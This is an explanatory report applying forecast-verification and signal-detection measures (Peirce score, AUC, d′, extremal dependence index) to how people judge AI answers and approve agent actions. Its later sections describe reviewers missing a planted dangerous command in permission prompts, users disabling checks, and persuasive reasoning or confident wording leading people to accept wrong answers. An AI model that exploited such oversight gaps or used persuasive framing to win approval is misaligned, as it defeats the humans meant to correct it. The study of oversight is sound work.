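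H and F avoid this problem, and so does any score calculated from them alone. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call such scores base-rate independent and compare them to the detection rate of a medical test, which stays the same however many people catch the disease. They add that the new cases must be of the same kind as the old, which matters for agents because a better agent may make subtler mistakes. F would then probably rise, reflecting a real change in how well the user can judge the work.

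### Finley's tornado forecasts

The problem with counting right decisions became famous in 1884. That spring, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives his claimed accuracy as 95.6% to 98.6%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) tabulates the pooled results.

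| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time and required no study of the weather. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle later called Finley's percentage a "striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations."

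Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. He predicted 55% of the tornadoes that occurred, and he predicted a tornado on only 2.6% of the occasions when none occurred. Later that year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published the score now named after him, which is 0.52 for Finley's forecasts and 0 for always forecasting "no tornado".

Peirce derived the score by imagining that a forecaster uses an infallible method for some fraction of the cases and guesses at random for the rest. The score is the fraction that would produce the observed hit and false-alarm rates. By this reasoning, the user who accepts at 0.7 or higher performs like someone who judges 14% of the tasks perfectly and accepts 93% of the others at random.

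Like Finley, a user reviewing an agent that rarely makes mistakes is trying to predict a rare event. If "tornado" stands for a mistake by the agent, the table describes a reviewer who rejects 100 of 2,803 actions and catches 28 of 51 mistakes. If we scored reviewers by how many decisions they got right, this one would rank below a colleague who approves everything and catches none of the mistakes.

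When mistakes are rare, each rejection of good work lowers Peirce's score only slightly. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, explains that correct forecasts of "no tornado" dominate the table, so the score comes close to the hit rate. If Finley had issued another 72 false alarms, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50, but the share of his tornado forecasts that came true would have dropped from 28% to 16%. A reviewer who rejects too much good work can therefore keep a respectable Peirce score while colleagues learn to ignore the rejections. Splitting the table both by the quality of the work and by the reviewer's decision would reveal this.

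### The ROC curve and the area under it

Each bar the user might set gives a different pair of H and F. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. It runs from (0, 0), where the user rejects everything, to (1, 1), where the user accepts everything. The user in the example has points at (0.40, 0.69) and (0.80, 0.94). Accepting work at random gives a point on the diagonal, and the Peirce score is a point's height above that diagonal.

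The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the user's discrimination at every bar. Joining the four points with straight lines divides the area into three strips:

- From F = 0 to 0.40, the area is 0.40 × (0 + 0.686)/2 = 0.137.
- From 0.40 to 0.80, it is 0.40 × (0.686 + 0.943)/2 = 0.326.
- From 0.80 to 1, it is 0.20 × (0.943 + 1)/2 = 0.194.

The total is 0.66. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen correct task got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The 70 correct and 30 incorrect tasks make 2,100 pairs. The correct task has the higher rating in 972 of them and the ratings tie in 816, so the AUC is again (972 + 816/2)/2,100 = 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

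As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, the ROC curve stays the same if the forecaster changes the numbers but keeps their order, so it measures discrimination but not calibration. The timid user who gave 0.6 to every correct task and 0.4 to every incorrect one has a perfect AUC of 1. Ben, who rated text edits 90% and database changes 50%, has an AUC of 0.74, as does the user who rated them 72% and 68%. Ana, who said 70% every time, has an AUC of 0.5 despite perfect calibration.

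### Sensitivity and criterion

The user's Peirce score doubled when they demanded more evidence before accepting work, so the score depends on both how well a person can tell good work from bad and how much evidence they require. Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists use it for any task in which someone must decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is present.

The theory supposes that each piece of work leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is, which can be placed on a single scale. Correct work tends to leave a better impression than incorrect work, but the two overlap. In the standard version both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts whatever falls above a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c,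 is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell correct work from incorrect. A negative c means the user is lenient and leans towards accepting, and a positive c means the user is strict.

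For the user who accepts at 0.7 or higher, z(H) is 1.58 and z(F) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.74 and c is −1.21. With the cutoff at 0.9, z(H) is 0.48 and z(F) is −0.25, so d′ is still 0.74 but c is −0.12. Under the theory, the whole change comes from the cutoff, which is correct because the user's ratings did not change.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to tests in which people check AI-written statements, but it treats errors as the thing to detect, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. It describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so the paper recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalizing people who change the true statements.

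In a small sample, a user may accept every correct piece of work, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of acceptances and one to the total, so 70 out of 70 becomes 70.5 out of 71, or 0.993.

A low d′ doesn't show whether the user overlooked the relevant cues or had no access to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, distinguishes between these two causes. A user who sees only an agent's optimistic summary may have a d′ near zero however carefully they read it.

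A change in c isn't necessarily a fault either. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes people who work with automatic alarms. If the alarm is trustworthy, they should demand less evidence of danger when it sounds and more when it stays silent. Similarly, a user can reasonably demand less evidence before accepting code that has passed its tests. How much evidence the user should demand depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

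### Equal performance with a different threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used d′ and c to look for effects of AI advice that accuracy would miss. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some sets contained misleading words that suggested a false theme. The participants worked under one of five conditions:

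- no AI help
- a yes-or-no recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations
- tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation

The researchers selected outputs from the language model GPT-4 so that 70% were correct. Each participant did ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, which Benk and Miller measured with Brier scores, or in d′, but they did differ in the criterion, c. Compared with its value for people working alone, c was 0.19 lower for people given a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower for those also given an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation with tools. The difference of 0.09 for people given tools but no recommendation was not significant. People who saw a bare or explained recommendation also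 lowered their threshold between the two rounds of trials, while people working alone or without a recommendation kept theirs.

At equal sensitivity, a lower threshold means accepting more false themes and missing fewer real ones. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden this change in the mix of errors. The change matters a great deal in work such as forensic matching, Benk and Miller's motivating example, where a false match can mean accusing the wrong person.

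It is less clear whether the shift should be called a "bias". The baseline c in the paper's model was 1.16, which is very strict, and the recommendations moved people towards the neutral value of zero but not close to it. If missing a real theme were as bad as accepting a false one, that could be an improvement. The criterion here also measures how readily people say that a theme is present. Since the AI could recommend either answer, a lower c doesn't directly show that people became readier to accept its advice. Ten trials in each round also give only rough estimates of each person's H and F, so "no significant difference" in d′ is a weaker finding than the "identical" performance that the paper describes.

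Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. But their participants were lay people, and they compared how strict people were. Experts and novices could be equally strict even if a recommendation influenced one group more.

### Why common scores fail when errors are rare

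As agents improve, their mistakes become rarer, and most scores then approach a fixed value whatever the reviewer does. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, worked out what values several common scores approach as an event becomes very rare. The share of right decisions goes to 1, even for random forecasts. Peirce's score goes to 0 unless the hit rate levels off above 0, which they say nobody has documented for a weather forecasting system. The fall in Peirce's score gives the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill.

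Signal detection theory shows how this could happen to someone reviewing an agent. From here on, the event is an error by the agent, so H is the share of errors the reviewer rejects and F is the share of correct work the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and always rejects as many pieces of work as there are errors. When errors become rarer, the reviewer has to reject less work and so requires stronger evidence for each rejection. As a result, the reviewer accepts a larger share of the errors.

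| Work that is incorrect | Errors caught (H) | Right decisions | Peirce skill score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 92.2% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 32% | 98.6% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 99.8% | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The reviewer in the bottom row catches about 130 times as many errors as chance would, despite a low Peirce score. Someone who rejected 0.1% of the work at random would catch only 0.1% of the errors.

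The last column is one of two measures that Ferro and Stephenson proposed for this situation. The extremal dependence index is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

It runs from −1 to 1, and random rejection scores 0. Because it uses logarithms, it responds to how fast the hit rate shrinks as errors become rarer, and so it can stay well above zero while H and F both approach it. The symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H:

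SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)]

SEDI gives the same answer whether the analyst treats the errors or the correct work as the event, and EDI generally doesn't.

Ferro and Stephenson tested the indices on 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate fell towards zero, but both indices settled near two-thirds. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, found that EDI also gave consistent assessments of wind forecasts when the events were common, which would make it useful for comparing a mediocre agent's reviewers with an excellent agent's. EDI isn't perfectly stable, though. In the table it falls from 0.73 to 0.55 with no change in d′, and if the bell curves held exactly it would keep falling very slowly towards zero.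 Nobody seems to know whether it would do the same for people who review agents, or level off as it did for the Scottish rainfall forecasts.

EDI also gives a perfect 1 to a reviewer who rejects every error, even if they reject half of the correct work too. SEDI avoids this, but it is undefined if any cell of the table is empty, which happens easily when errors are rare. Both indices are imprecise when data are scarce. By Ferro and Stephenson's standard error formula, the middle row's 0.63 would have a 95% margin of about 0.09 on either side after 10,000 pieces of work with 100 errors. After 1,000 pieces with ten errors, the margin would be about 0.27, wider than the range of the column.

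Ferro and Stephenson advise calculating both indices only after adjusting the forecasts so that the number of predicted events equals the number observed. This is easy for rainfall, because the forecast is an amount and the analyst can move the threshold. For yes-or-no acceptance, it is the most awkward requirement. If a reviewer clicked "reject" 100 times when there were 51 errors, the analyst can't adjust the number of rejections to match unless the reviewer also recorded how confident they were.

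### What a bare acceptance cannot reveal

A record of acceptances at one threshold gives a single point on the ROC curve, and many curves pass through that point. Joining it to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.57 for a user who accepts at 0.7 or higher, and 0.64 if the same user accepts at 0.9 or higher. The full set of ratings gives 0.66. Calculating d′ selects one of the possible curves by assuming bell curves of equal width, and we can't tell from a single point whether that assumption is right.

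The record also can't produce a calibration curve, because it contains no probabilities to compare with the success rates. A user who rated the same tasks 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2 and accepted anything above 0.5 would leave the same acceptance table as the user who said 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and accepted at 0.7 or higher. Yet the first user is underconfident about most of the work, and the second is overconfident about all of it.

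Yes-or-no acceptances keep only part of the 0.018 resolution of the three ratings. With the lower bar, resolution is 0.010, the same as in the previous section, because the accepted and rejected tasks form the same two groups as the analyst's two bins. With the higher bar, it is 0.015. The lost resolution reflects what the user knew but could not express with a yes or a no.

People may also change their threshold for accepting from one case to the next. Suppose the user accepts at 0.7 or higher on busy days and at 0.9 on quiet days, with an equal mix of tasks on each. The pooled record has an H of 81% and an F of 60%, which gives a d′ of 0.64, lower than the 0.74 the user had on every day. An analyst who saw only the acceptances would mistake the inconsistency for poorer judgement.

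## How well do people judge whether an AI answer is correct?

Few experiments have people estimate the probability that an AI's answer is right, which is needed to compute a calibration score. Most record only whether people accept the answer, or how they rate its accuracy on a five-point scale. Across these experiments, people who can't check an answer tend to be only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They can do much better when the AI gives an informative confidence figure and they quickly learn whether each answer was right.

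### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a forecast verification study of trust in AI. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some rated answers to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high school physics, which most of them could not have answered unaided. Others rated short answers to trivia questions.

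The researchers compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

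Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration gap as the difference between people's expected calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap as the difference between their AUCs. Both gaps appeared with all three models when people saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
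| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging whether the answers were correct. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, and the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical (0.289 and 0.292).

Most of the error on the multiple-choice questions was overconfidence, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated it. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the set contained more answers the model was unsure of than an ordinary mix would. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the questions correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Someone whose trust matched a model's everyday accuracy would have looked overconfident on this set. The wide spread of confidence may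 also have raised the models' AUC. The AUC formula printed in the paper counts ties as zero, although the statistic it is based on normally counts them as half. If the analysis used the printed formula, it understated how well people told right answers from wrong ones when they often repeated the same round number.

In a second experiment, the responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. More assured wording and longer explanations both raised people's confidence. Yet the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words, which the researchers interpreted as moderate evidence of no difference. The opening phrase was unrelated to the model's confidence in this experiment, which may be why both figures are lower than those for ordinary explanations.

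Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. Because this was a simulation, no participant had a session in which every explanation matched, or the chance to learn that the wording reflected the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, matching did not make those answers more accurate, because participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it.

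### How far a model's own confidence separates right from wrong

Closing the discrimination gap would help people only as far as the model's confidence is informative. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found that the AUC of models' confidence mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. That share would fall to about 28% with an AUC of 0.85, and below 5% only with an AUC of 0.95 or more. A person who accepted or rejected answers purely by the model's confidence would face the same trade-off.

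Results for newer models vary with the task and with how researchers obtain the confidence figure. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, but the confidence it gave afterwards had an AUC of 0.791. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two of them beat the human tester's Brier score, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so the figure mainly indicated which model had produced it.

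The confidence a chatbot states in its reply also differs from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later either committed to the answer or abstained. The stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. An AUC of 0.75 for internal probabilities is therefore weak evidence of how well stated confidence predicts correctness. Users can't easily look up a model's calibration, either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration, but that later releases did not.

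### Later studies of people's judgments

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are old models, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with a frontier model from 2026. The result isn't obvious, because newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot and the explanations may be more convincing.

In a much larger but simpler test, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine and asked them to rate the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. An analyst can't score these ratings for calibration because "4 out of 5" isn't a probability. Most of the conversations included a sign of the chatbot's confidence or its sources. These signs slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer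 was right. In the team's separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge how accurate a chatbot's answers are.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a newer kind of model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The values in the last two columns below come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published acceptance rates.

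| What people saw with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and the full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

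In the table, people who read the full reasoning and people who read two-sided arguments both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, and d′ was slightly higher with the full reasoning. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and that the full reasoning was persuasive but not informative. The full reasoning made people readier to accept any answer, while the two-sided arguments left their criterion for accepting one where it was with no explanation. That is still a reason to prefer two-sided arguments when accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. But each condition had only about 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, so even the large difference in d′ between the full reasoning and no explanation could be due to chance.

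Knowledge of the particular problem mattered more. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not know how to solve the problem.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but a plain step-by-step account was better for checking. With the preferred formats, people more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to verify.

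### Learning what a confidence figure means

In all of these studies, people judged answers without getting feedback as they went. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested the effect of feedback. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence was roughly accurate, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the condition. In the reversed condition, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

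| The AI's confidence | Right judgments, trials 1–10 | Right judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence almost perfectly, but 44% of those shown reversed confidence figures never got reliably above chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. On average, participants in the reversed condition at first accepted 51% of the AI's correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, a Peirce score of −0.17. By the end, they accepted 73% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones, a score of 0.38.

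Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, a, into the participant's own belief that the AI is right, v:

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[a/(1 − a)]

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every belief, and w is how strongly a person responds to differences in the AI's stated confidence. At the start, the average participant treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. When the AI was overconfident, participants' b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. In the reversed condition, participants who learned ended with a w of −2.15, while those who didn't ended with a w near zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's stated confidence.

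As long as w is positive in the formula, higher stated confidence always produces higher belief, so the participants' beliefs ranked the AI's answers in the same order at the end as at the start. The participants improved by moving their threshold to the right place and applying it more consistently. Only those who reversed the sign of w changed the ranking.

These results are a best case. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, whereas real models mostly score 0.70 to 0.85. Participants also got feedback within seconds, while people who use AI at work may wait weeks to find out whether an answer was right, or never find out. They may also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the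 answer that was accurate or came from the cited source.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026), 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. They got no explanation of how far to trust the confidence figures. The advice was right for ten puzzles. Seeing it raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with what the researchers call calibrated confidence, but by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated confidence.

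People followed the confidence label even when it was misleading. Those who started with a right answer often abandoned it when the AI confidently gave a wrong one, and those who started with a wrong answer tended to ignore the AI's right answer if its confidence was low. The researchers' index of rejecting correct advice was 0.54 for puzzles where the AI's confidence was calibrated and 6.29 for puzzles where it was miscalibrated. An index of 1 would mean that people rejected correct advice as often as they accepted it.

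However, "calibrated" here means that confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. Forecasters would call this perfect discrimination, and in the miscalibrated puzzles it was perfectly reversed. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, not of a single piece of advice. The experiment therefore shows the value of confidence that separates right from wrong advice, but provides little evidence about confidence that is consistently too high or too low. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 18-point gap.

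### Accepting and rejecting advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance on a larger scale by combining ten datasets, with 1,229 people and almost 42,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

People's first judgments disagreed with the AI's advice in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. The high rejection rate came mostly from sticking to their first answer, rather than from spotting the AI's errors. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so always following its advice would have done better than people's own choices, which were right roughly 52% of the time.

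The researchers compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which the AI and one person judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. Across all cases, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The table covers only the disagreements, and its last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

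| | Person who saw the AI's advice | Second person who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided with the AI when it was wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Right decisions | 52% | 62% |

Berger and colleagues say advice works less well because people don't discriminate well enough between good and bad advice, and because they take too little advice overall. The pooled figures mainly support the second reason. The person breaking the tie was hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but sided with the AI far more often, which helped because it was usually right. The pooled figures hide large differences between tasks. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so taking more advice would have helped a great deal. For book reviews, where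 people were right 88% of the time, the advice method could have caught up only if people had discriminated much better.

### Learning caution without learning which cases are hard

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that used Murphy's decomposition. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The scores therefore measure people's judgment of the images, not their trust in the AI. The experiment is still relevant because it shows whether calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same.

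Participants first judged 100 images with feedback. They then judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each judgment, and took a final test with no feedback and no AI. The AI was about 94% accurate in every condition, but each of the three groups saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

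| Group | Reliability at the start | Change by the test | Resolution at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | −0.020 | 0.058 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | Almost none | 0.059 |
| Categories only | 0.067 | Almost none | 0.047 |

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its resolution also rose by 0.010, but the researchers could not distinguish this from the smaller changes in the other two groups. Half of the cells were blasts, so uncertainty was 0.25, and the group's Brier score at the start was about 0.063 − 0.058 + 0.25 = 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The participants had some ability to tell the cells apart, but their extreme answers cancelled the benefit. Almost half of their probabilities were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

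The researchers tested whether the cautious AI had taught people which cells were difficult or only to be less extreme about everything. They corrected each person's answers for general overconfidence and checked whether the corrected answers separated the cells better than before. The improvement was very slight, and it was no larger in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw categories. People had apparently learned the AI's general level of caution but not which cells most needed it. This last analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs.

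The same display could make people trust the AI too little. Someone who took the cautious probabilities at face value would underestimate a system that was right 94% of the time. We don't know whether people would do this, because the experiment did not measure how likely participants thought the AI was to be correct.

### When confidence changes but discrimination does not

In these experiments, a longer explanation, an assured tone or seeing another judge's caution was enough to shift people's overall confidence and readiness to accept answers. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was harder to improve. It improved most clearly when people had information about the individual answer, such as knowledge of the problem or an informative confidence figure they had learned to interpret.

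Raising users' confidence in all of an agent's work can improve their calibration by accident. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and its users give each piece of work an 85% chance of being correct. If longer explanations raised their estimate to 95%, their calibration error would fall from 0.10 to zero. They would be no better at telling which 5% of the work was wrong, and they might check less of it.

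If the agent were right only 75% of the time, the same shift would instead worsen calibration, increasing the error from 0.10 to 0.20. Discrimination would again stay the same. Researchers who reported only calibration could therefore recommend long explanations for the first agent and advise against them for the second, although the explanations didn't help anyone find a mistake in either case.

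## How well do people tell good agent actions from bad ones?

In experiments where researchers knew which of an agent's actions or results were bad, people usually let a large share of the bad ones through, often with high confidence.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

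The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result in August 2026 to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measures how often a group catches such a command and can't show how good any individual is at it.

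People catch threats much more often when they are looking for them. A developer's blog post, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on an online game in which players approved or rejected agents' commands. Across 40,000 plays, players missed about a third of the threats, whereas 86% of the testers missed theirs. The game wasn't a controlled study, and some of its "correct" answers were debatable. For example, one command involved a shell settings file. Some developers keep passwords for online services in that file, so the command could cause a serious leak on one computer and be much less risky on another.

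### Combining two rejection rates

A rejection rate for dangerous commands measures discrimination only alongside a rejection rate for safe ones. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%. Suppose we treat all of those ordinary commands as safe and put the two rates together:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

Peirce skill score = 0.136 − 0.03 = 0.106

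The 13.6% comes from paid testers in an artificial environment and the 3% from customers doing their own work, so the two figures don't describe the same people. If they did, those people would have a modest ability to recognise danger but approve nearly everything anyway. To calculate the testers' d′, we would need to know how often they rejected ordinary commands. If they rejected 1% of them, their d′ was 1.23. If they rejected 10%, it was only 0.18, and if they rejected 13.6%, they couldn't tell the dangerous command from the rest at all. Some of the commands the customers rejected may also have been harmful, so the 3% may not all be false alarms.

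The same gap makes the fall from 17% to 5% hard to interpret. If testers kept rejecting 3% of ordinary commands, their d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they became much worse at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones during long sessions. If their rejections of ordinary commands also fell, from about 4% to a little under 1%, their d′ stayed at 0.78 and they only became more lenient. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures also come from different people.

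### Why 97% approval is ambiguous

An approval rate as high as 97% is, on its own, weak evidence that many users are clicking through by reflex. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means they are, and that may be true. Here are four situations in which a user approves 970 of 1,000 commands.

| Bad commands among the 1,000 | Bad commands approved | Good commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
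| 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 200 | 170 | 0 |

The user in the top row judges every command correctly. The user in the second row has the same agent but rejects commands at random. The user in the third row is under-reliant, because every command they rejected was fine. The user in the bottom row never rejects a good command but lets through 170 bad ones. We can tell these users apart only if we know which commands were bad.

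Approval says even less about calibration, since a click records no probability.

The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts people still see. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. People who never want to reject anything can stop the prompts from appearing, which removes them from the approval rate.

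### Plans as the unit of review

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan appears once per task instead of dozens of times, and users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and some idea of what else is on the computer. This is a reason to ask people for fewer, larger decisions.

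A 39% rejection rate isn't evidence that people judge plans well. Users may reject an acceptable plan because it doesn't suit them or because they want a different approach. If only 10% of plans were bad, at least 29 of every 39 rejected plans would be good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation, found that plausible-looking plans easily misled users about how far to trust the agent.

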